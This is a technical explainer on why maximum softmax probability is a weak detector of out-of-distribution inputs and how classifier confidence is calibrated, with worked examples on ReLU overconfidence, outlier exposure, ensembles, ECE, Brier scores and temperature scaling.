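The argument for using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detector is that a classifier is unsure which label to give an unfamiliar input but not a familiar one, so low confidence is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

If both premises tend to hold, even with exceptions, the MSP is usually higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. It was usually higher for CIFAR-10 photos than for photos of scenes, but it barely separated newswire from weblogs.

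Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detecting OOD inputs by softmax confidence conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known label is correct, while OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier's probabilities express label uncertainty, but the MSP uses them as a proxy for OOD uncertainty. Li and colleagues call this approach "fundamentally flawed" and extend the criticism to the maximum logit, energy and distance scores, because these also come from a classifier trained only on known classes.

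### Confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Their main example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Training rewards the classifier only for features that separate cats from dogs, which might include a long snout. If the airplane's nose activates that feature, the classifier may answer "dog" with high confidence. The lack of fur would distinguish the airplane from both animals, but cats and dogs both have fur, so training does not reward the classifier for detecting it.

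Li and colleagues produced the same failure in a small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10. The network confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its MSPs for dogs were almost the same as its MSPs for real trucks, so no threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

Measuring distances between features does not avoid the problem. Another network learned to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It did not need the details that distinguish cats from dogs to do this, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

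Larger networks fail in similar ways. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often assigned very high confidence to images from the "striped" class of Textures, a collection of photos of surfaces and patterns. Every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tried on this class did about as well as guessing.

To estimate how much of the detection error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photos from those of OOD photos. A real detector could not do this, since it has no OOD photos to learn from. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photos from classes outside the usual 1,000. Li and colleagues describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear rule might find differences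 that a linear one misses, and earlier layers of the network may hold information missing from the last features.

A detection score can also fail to make good use of helpful features. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other datasets.

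### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that, for a large family of networks, confidence almost always rises on inputs extremely far from the training data, though one might expect it to fall.

The family consists of networks built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. A network made of such parts divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

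z_i(x) = v_i · x + a_i.

Now start at the origin and move outward in a fixed direction u, so that the input at distance α is x = αu. The regions are convex, which means that a straight path never returns to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of any two classes k and i is

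z_k − z_i = α(v_k − v_i) · u + (a_k − a_i).

Let k be the class whose logit rises fastest along the path. Its gap over every other class then grows in proportion to α. The MSP depends only on these gaps:

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_k − z_i))), with the sum over all classes i other than k.

As the gaps grow, every exponential in the sum shrinks toward zero and the MSP approaches 1, unless two classes tie exactly for the fastest rise.

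Suppose that the logits for fox, deer and hare in the final region are 0.2α, 0.1α and 0.

| Distance α | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 |
| 50 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 |

Using the maximum logit instead of the softmax confidence would not help here, because it also rises, from 2 to 20. It would fall only in directions where all the logits decrease.

The derivation uses no facts about the training data, so adding familiar photos to that data cannot remove the effect. How much the effect matters in practice is harder to judge. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move outward forever, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that confidence on images therefore can't become arbitrarily high in this way. The theorem explains why confidence need not drop for inputs far from the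 training data, but it doesn't predict how a given classifier will score a photo of a car.

Within a bounded range, training can lower confidence on inputs from outside the training distribution. One approach adds such inputs to the training data and penalizes confident predictions on them, but covering the space takes many inputs. Hein and colleagues proposed a stricter version that searches the neighborhood of each added input for the point where the classifier is most confident and lowers the confidence there. They found that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and left the error rate on the original task about the same.

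### Familiar inputs with several valid labels

The argument for the MSP also assumes that familiar inputs get high confidence. ImageNet gives each photo a single label, but many of its photos show objects from several classes. A photo of a desk might include a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each with its own class. A classifier that divides its probability among these classes gives the photo a low MSP, even though the photo comes from the same source as the training data.

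Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out the ImageNet photos with more than one valid label. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet and a much larger one, ViT-G/14, trained on an internet-scale collection of images. On average, label uncertainty was significantly higher for the multi-label photos than for other ImageNet photos. The AUROC for separating only the multi-label photos from ImageNet-OOD was around 60%. This held for logit-based scores generally, although in theory the maximum logit can stay high when two labels are equally plausible.

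An overall AUROC can hide such a result because it is an average over the groups in the familiar data, weighted by their size. If a fifth of the familiar photos had several valid labels and an AUROC of 60%, and the rest had an AUROC of 85%, the overall figure would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%. That looks respectable, but the detector would be little better than chance (50%) at telling crowded desks from new kinds of object.

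### Failure rates on images and text

Li and colleagues also measured how often the detector accepts unfamiliar images. They tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar dataset and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photos, as the unfamiliar ones. The MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5%. The averages for the maximum logit, energy and the entropy of the probabilities were also above 60%.

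A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the MSP carries information about unfamiliarity. But it is a weak filter, since about two in three unfamiliar images pass through. The rate varied with the kind of image; for ResNet-50, it was 77.4% on ImageNet-OOD and 66.2% on Textures.

The text experiment used a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar test examples. The researchers then tested it on two other datasets: SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which is drawn from questions and answers about Wikipedia articles.

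| FPR95 | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

On SNLI, every score performed no better than chance. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a model that handles captions well should be no less confident on it. It is debatable whether a detector should flag such inputs at all. The failure on QNLI is clearer because QNLI is a different task, which Multi-NLI's three labels do not fit.

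### Outlier exposure, extra classes and ensembles

If unfamiliar inputs don't lower a classifier's confidence by themselves, training might make them do so. Outlier exposure adds a set of OOD examples to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees one. The loss has two terms:

L = (average of CE(f(x), y) over ID examples) + α · (average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers).

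CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the constant α here sets how much the outliers count. For three classes, the second term is smallest when each class gets a probability of one third, where the cross-entropy is log 3 ≈ 1.10. An outlier with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 would have a cross-entropy of 1.84, so training pushes its probabilities closer together.

Li and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using photos from TinyImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of most of the datasets with new classes. It did not help with MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from the outlier photos.

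The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos. Accuracy fell by over 10% on photos of the same classes that came from other collections or had added noise, blur or similar damage. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including some unusual pictures of things it was supposed to recognize.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else, but this works only if the examples of that class represent what will turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

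Ensembles take a different approach. Several networks learn the same task separately, and the detector looks at how much they disagree. Suppose two networks give a photo probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for fox and deer, but in opposite directions. Their average is 0.5 for each animal. Two networks that both answer 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average, but they agree that the photo is ambiguous. The following equation separates the two cases:

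entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.693 both when the networks contradict each other and when both answer 0.5 and 0.5. In the first case, each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 measures their disagreement. In the second, each prediction alone also has an entropy of 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from limited data. It seems a natural measure of unfamiliarity because it is low for photos that are merely ambiguous.

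Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is still uncertainty about the label. They argue that unlimited familiar data would determine the model's parameters and eliminate the disagreement. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, but the detector would have no signal for identifying them. They illustrate this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about the weights of its last layer. As they added training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

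The argument is convincing for a last layer with fixed features, as in that experiment, but less so for ensembles of whole networks. Two large networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ elsewhere, because familiar data need not determine how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. Their disagreement could therefore persist, but it may not appear on the inputs a user wants to catch.

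### Low confidence as a warning of errors

A low MSP for the desk photo is a false alarm when used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is useful for detecting errors, since the classifier may well choose a label that the dataset counts as wrong. Detecting errors is the task at which the MSP did well in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests.

The airplane is a problem for both users because it is unfamiliar and the label "dog" is wrong, yet the MSP is high. Ambiguous familiar inputs are therefore a problem only for people who care where an input came from, while confident answers to unfamiliar inputs are a problem for anyone who relies on the MSP.

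Pretraining on large and varied data reduces the second problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A network that has learned to recognize many kinds of object is more likely to have features that distinguish a new kind. On Textures, the MSP's FPR95 was 71.0% for ResNet-18, a small network trained only on ImageNet, and 48.0% for ViT-G/14. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected out-of-distribution inputs better by MSP. The relation was roughly linear up to about 75% accuracy, above which the choice of pretraining data made more difference.

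Some of the gain may come from the networks' familiarity with the subjects of the photos. The best networks in that comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photos come, so these subjects were not new to them even though they fell outside the 1,000 classes the networks had to label. The AUROC of these networks on ImageNet-OOD jumped while their accuracy hardly changed.

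Even with features from a model as large as ViT-G/14, the linear classifier that had access to OOD photos fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse. Pretraining makes the MSP more useful for judging an input's origin, but the MSP still does not directly measure unfamiliarity.

### Which shifts a detector should flag

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy on altered photos, but this matters only if the classifier is supposed to label such photos rather than reject them. Li and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, think that many users would prefer a correct label under mild covariate shift. For example, a medical classifier should handle images from another hospital, and a digit classifier should handle typed instead of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues also note that convolutional networks respond in much the same way wherever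 an object appears in the frame, and that designers often train on altered copies of images so that predictions stay the same when the lighting or the crop changes. They argue that using those same predictions to detect such changes therefore works against the design.

Full-spectrum tests count both ordinary and altered images of known classes as ID, and only new classes as OOD. If foxes are a known class and badgers are not, a good detector must accept a sketch of a fox and flag a sharp photo of a badger. Guglielmo and Masana ran such a test with ImageNet as the ID dataset. The MSP had an AUROC of 67.7% and an FPR95 of 72.2%, compared with 81.6% and 57.1% in their standard test on ResNet-50. Energy had a higher AUROC than the MSP in the standard test (84.0%) but a slightly lower one in the full-spectrum test (66.7%). Altered images of known classes evidently get low enough scores from both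 methods to be confused with images of new classes.

In practice, bad conditions affect familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. When fog settles over a road, it blurs the known vehicles and the unknown ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, simulated this by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to both ImageNet photos and five OOD datasets. The average AUROCs were:

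| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

The MSP's FPR95 rose from 44.6% to 71.6%. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell far below 50%, meaning that corrupted photos of familiar things were usually scored as more unusual than corrupted photos of new things. The score measures distance from the clean training data, and the corruption had moved both kinds of photo away from that data.

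DART, the researchers' own method, uses the MSP to sort the first batch of images roughly into familiar and unfamiliar, and computes the average features of each group. It then scores new images by their relative distance to the two averages, which it updates with every batch. Its results show that the two groups can remain separable under heavy corruption even when the MSP no longer separates them well. However, the conditions were favorable, because half of each batch was OOD and the OOD images came from one dataset at a time. In a harder test that mixed all five OOD datasets, DART's AUROC was 68.1%.

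All these tests count flagging an altered image of a known class as a mistake. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the opposite position for some medical images. Photos of skin lesions sometimes contain ink marks from a doctor's pen or a color chart beside the lesion. These artifacts don't change the correct label, benign or malignant, but they make a classifier's predictions worse. The records that accompany the images don't mention the artifacts, so a detector has to find them in the image.

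Existing detectors find out-of-distribution inputs unreliably. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods on images containing unfamiliar artifacts and found that most did better when the artifact resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The researchers also recolored the charts that appear in some photos, leaving the rest of each image unchanged, and so ruled out other differences between the photos as the cause.

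This result shows that stranger inputs can be harder to detect. The distance scores seem to do worse because color changes move an image's features in directions where familiar images also vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to those directions. Scores based on the classifier's outputs, which include the MSP, had smaller drops than the distance scores.

The two positions can be reconciled because Li and colleagues have in mind mild changes that a good classifier can handle, while Anthony and colleagues have in mind changes that spoil its predictions. For a user who cares about correct labels, the choice between them depends on the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, and measuring that requires labeled examples of those images.

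Detecting covariate shift before it does any harm can also be useful. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, observe that a gradual change in medical or sensor data can be an early sign that predictions are about to become unreliable. In other applications, such as recognizing AI-generated images, the user's goal is to find the shift itself.

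They tested 14 OOD scores on four altered versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photos collected by the original procedure, and GenImage of images of the same classes made by generative models. Both are mild shifts. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photos. The AUROCs for separating each set from ordinary ImageNet photos included:

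| Score | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.5% | 59.2% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Energy | 54.3% | 53.2% | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6% | 59.4% | 86.0% | 75.1% |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 90.6% | 92.9% | 72.0% | 77.7% |

On the mild shifts, most of the 14 scores had AUROCs between 54% and 59%. This may be good for generalization, because a classifier that is equally confident on new photos and old ones is treating them alike, but it makes the scores poor detectors of the shift. DisCoPatch, which learns from labeled examples of ordinary and shifted images, passed 90% on both mild shifts, so the images contain detectable differences. Gabetni and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a classifier discard these differences while keeping information about the class. They found that the middle layers of a vision transformer separated shifted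 images from ordinary ones better than the last layers did.

Their own detector uses a middle layer and needs less supervision. It starts with known ordinary images and an unlabeled pool that mixes ordinary and shifted ones. It marks the pool images closest to the known ones as ordinary and the most distant as shifted, extends both groups step by step to their neighbors, and trains a small classifier on the two groups. It averaged 97.9% AUROC on the mild shifts when half the pool was shifted.

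That success depends on a pool of images from the right kind of shift. A detector trained on the corrupted photos of ImageNet-C had an AUROC of 56.8% on GenImage, slightly below the 59.2% of the MSP, which uses no shifted images.

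## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

The detection tests so far used the MSP only to put inputs in order. But the MSP is also a probability, and a user may want to take it at face value. If the wildlife-camera classifier labels photos "fox" with a confidence of 0.8, are 80% of those photos really of foxes? A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the classifier's accuracy at every level:

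P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this probability over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a model is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. In the earlier label-shift example, the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 83% when deer became more common. If it gives every photo a confidence of 0.90, the score is calibrated before the shift and 7 percentage points too high after it, although the classifier hasn't changed.

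On photos of badgers, the MSP can't be calibrated. Every prediction is wrong, so a calibrated score would be 0, but the MSP of a three-class classifier never falls below one third.

### Top-class calibration and true class probabilities

The definition above is called top-class calibration because it concerns only the predicted class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2026) contrasts it with full calibration, which applies to the whole list of probabilities. Full calibration requires that, among all photos that get 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for hare, 20% show deer and 10% show hares.

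Both conditions concern averages over inputs with the same output, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to both sharp and blurred photos, and is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is 80% and the score is calibrated, even though 0.8 is too low for the sharp photos and too high for the blurred ones.

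A much stronger condition is that every output equals the true class probability for that input, P(y|x). This is hard to check because a test set usually has only one label per input, which doesn't show how often a different label would be correct for similar inputs.

### Expected calibration error

Few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers estimate calibration in groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

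ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, with the sum over all bins m.

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. Suppose a test has five predictions with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which three are right. Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.1 in the first bin and by 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

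The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions at 0.9 and five at 0.7, and gets four right in each group. With a separate bin for each group, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. With a single wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins can instead overstate the error. If every bin holds one prediction, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores close to 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.32 on average.

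Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that a low ECE can hide a few confident errors. If 10 of 1,000 predictions are wrong at a confidence of 0.99 and are the only ones in their bin, they add only 0.0099 to the ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which here would be 0.99. But this measure could also miss the errors if they shared a bin with enough correct predictions.

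The ECE also tends to be small when a classifier makes few mistakes. A classifier that is right 98% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 2%, even though its confidence is the same when it is wrong as when it is right.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence s with the outcome c, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong:

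Brier score = average of (s − c)².

A lower score is better. The squared differences for the ten predictions at 0.9 and 0.6 above add up to 2.05, so the score is 0.205. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that a multi-class version adds up the squared differences for all classes and runs from 0 to 2. Readers therefore need to check which version a paper uses.

The Brier score measures more than calibration. If predictions with the same confidence form a group, it splits into three parts:

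Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy a and equals a(1 − a). In the example, a is 0.7 and the groups have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205.

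Replacing all ten scores with 0.7 improves the ECE from 0.05 to zero but makes the Brier score slightly worse, at 0.210. The constant score no longer separates the group with 80% accuracy from the group with 60%, so the resolution is zero.

Real scores can differ in the same way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that language models state in words with a measure of consensus in their behavior. The two measures had ECEs of 3.6% and 4.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution. The figures come from partly different sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

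### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularized a simple way to calibrate a trained network, which they called temperature scaling:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labeled examples from the same distribution and save the logits.
3. Find the temperature T > 0 that minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label after dividing every logit by T.
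4. Divide the logits of every new input by this T before applying the softmax.

For logits of 3, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.84 at temperature T = 1, 0.63 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. Raising the temperature lowers the MSP, so an overconfident classifier needs a temperature above 1 and an underconfident one needs a temperature below 1.

For example, suppose a two-class model always gives its top class a logit of 2 and the other class 0. Its MSP is then 0.88, but only 70% of its held-out predictions are right. The loss in step 3 is smallest when the MSP equals 0.70, which requires 2/T = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so T ≈ 2.36. The match is exact because every input has the same gap between its logits. When the gaps vary, the same T still applies to every input, and it may leave some confidence levels too high and others too low.

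*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that T is easy to find because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The search fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 100%. If the set contains no errors only because it is small, lowering T this way makes overconfidence worse. One remedy the paper suggests is to forbid temperatures below 1.

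Dividing by a positive number keeps each input's logits in the same order, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method that is linear in the logits can guarantee this. They trace the method to a 1958 paper by the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on most of their image and text datasets:

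| Training data and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 (a small, older network) | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 newsgroups, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The large network's confidence on CIFAR-100 was much higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on them rose because the network's probability estimates got worse.

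More flexible methods can do better, but they can also overfit. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every class, raised the ECE of the large CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 25.49%. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that a version of matrix scaling with penalties suited to the amount of data and the number of classes did best on average for multi-class problems. Without such penalties, matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. For older models on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the unadjusted probabilities.

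Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score. Transforming a classifier's outputs can't add information about the labels, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

Even a well-fitted temperature may not produce the true class probabilities. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested this on datasets where many people had labeled each example, using the spread of their answers as a stand-in for the true probabilities. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the spread of human answers. On CIFAR-10 photos, where people mostly agree, the Brier scores from the two temperatures differed by 0.002 to 0.003. The average difference was 0.079 on pairs of sentences, where people often disagree about whether one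 implies the other.

The sentence result probably overstates the effect of the labels, because the two temperatures were also fitted to different examples. The temperature based on human answers came from half of the ambiguous test collection, and the other came from a separate validation set. For one model, changing the temperature cut the ECE from 24.1% to 4.1%, which suggests that the original temperature was also a poor fit for the examples.

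### Calibration of current networks

The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found is no longer universal. Hekler and colleagues tested several generations of image networks on ImageNet and found that the newer ones tended to be underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence indicated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 3.8%). Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

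The cause isn't clear, because the newer networks differ from the older ones in design, pretraining data and the techniques used to prevent overfitting, and Hekler and colleagues did not test these factors separately. The pattern also didn't hold on four medical image datasets, where ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were both better calibrated than the transformers. Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured ECEs of 3.4% to 4.3% before calibration, close to the figures from 2017.

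Mattei and Loureiro cite earlier findings that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse. A model's age or accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its calibration, so users have to measure it on their own data.

### Calibration without detection

The ten predictions at 0.9 and 0.6 show that calibration and ranking are separate properties. The AUROC in the table compares correct predictions with wrong ones and counts ties as half. The last row replaces each score s with 0.5 + s/100, which puts all the scores between 0.5 and 0.51.

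| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 62% |
| 0.7 for every prediction | 0 | 0.210 | 50% |
| 0.509 and 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.247 | 62% |

The constant score equals the overall accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't detect errors because any threshold accepts either every input or none. The squeezed scores detect errors exactly as well as the original ones but are badly calibrated. Both results also hold for detecting OOD inputs.

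Both patterns occur in language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found the MSP well suited to ranking answers but less useful when a user needs calibrated probabilities. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the opposite case, a well-calibrated score for a model that answers wrongly 25% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% with this score would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers.

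Recalibration usually does little for ranking. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores keeps the inputs in the same order, while a function that gives many inputs the same value, such as binning, loses part of that order. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared networks' scores with an ideal score that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved the ECE but hardly brought the networks closer to this ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more because it changed which predictions ranked highest.

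Changing how a network learns can improve its probabilities and harm detection. Label smoothing trains a network to give a little probability to the wrong classes instead of aiming for 100% on the correct one. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, compared it with ordinary training and with temperature scaling, using the MSP to detect images from other datasets:

| OOD detection, AUROC | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
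|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.8% | 80.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 72.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

On all three datasets, both methods lowered the average −log p of the correct label on familiar test images. This measure, like the Brier score, depends on more than calibration. But label smoothing made detection much worse on two of the datasets, so better probabilities on familiar images do not guarantee better OOD detection.

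Calibration and ranking are not fully independent. If every output equaled the true class probability for its input, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would be the exact chance that the prediction is right, and no other score based on the input could rank errors better. Calibration of the top class alone does not guarantee this. Even true probabilities on familiar inputs would not make the MSP a good detector of out-of-distribution inputs, since ambiguous familiar photos would still get low scores.

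### How temperature reorders inputs

Raising the temperature lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of every input, unless all its logits are equal. Some inputs' MSPs fall more than others, so the ranking of inputs can change. ODIN relies on this reordering at very high temperatures, but it can also happen at the modest temperatures used for calibration. Suppose a model has three classes, and one photo clearly shows either a fox or a deer, with logits of 3 for fox, 2.9 for deer and −10 for the third class. Another photo is vague but looks slightly more like a fox, with logits of 1, 0.2 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the vague photo has the slightly higher MSP, 0.527 against 0.525. At a temperature of 2, its MSP is lower, 0.427 against 0.512.

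| Photo | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox or deer (3, 2.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| Vague (1, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.527 | 0.427 |

The vague photo scores slightly higher than the fox-or-deer photo at T = 1 but much lower at T = 2, because both of its other classes gain probability. In the fox-or-deer photo, the hare logit is so low that the hare still gets almost no probability at T = 2, and the MSP stays close to one half. A threshold of 0.526 would accept only the vague photo at T = 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept only the fox-or-deer photo at T = 2.

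This can't happen with only two classes, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in order. With more classes, the order can change more than once. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, A, B and C. From highest to lowest MSP, the order is B, A, C at T = 0.3, then A, B, C at T = 1, and A, C, B at T = 3.

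Changing the temperature can change how softmax confidence ranks inputs, so the temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best detection. Temperature scaling, which was meant for calibration, raised the AUROC by only 0.5 to 1.3 points in tests by Kalampalikis and colleagues. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead chooses the temperature by how well the scores rank correct predictions above wrong ones. This choice matters only for scores that use the softmax, because the maximum logit and the gap between the two largest logits rank inputs in the same order at every temperature.

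## How a change of domain distorts calibrated confidence

Suppose the wildlife-camera classifier gives 300 photos a confidence of 0.8. It correctly labels 90% of the 200 easy photos, taken in good light, and 60% of the 100 hard photos, taken at dusk. That makes 180 + 60 = 240 correct labels, or 80%, so the score is calibrated at 0.8. The owner then moves the camera to a darker wood, where only 100 of every 300 photos with this score are easy. The classifier now labels 90 + 120 = 210 of them correctly, or 70%. A confidence of 0.8 is now ten percentage points too high, even though no photo's correct label has changed and the classifier is as accurate on each kind of photo as before.

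With these two kinds of photo, the accuracy at a score of 0.8 can be anywhere between 60% and 90%, depending on the mix. Moving to a brighter wood would make the classifier underconfident. Photos of a kind missing from the calibration data, such as ones taken through a cracked lens, could have an accuracy outside this range.

The general statement needs a little notation. Call the domain used for calibration the source and the new one the target, and let a(x) be the chance that the classifier's label for input x is correct. The accuracy at score s in either domain is the average of a(x) over the inputs that get that score there:

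P_source(correct | score = s) = average of a(x) over source inputs with score s,

P_target(correct | score = s) = average of a(x) over target inputs with score s.

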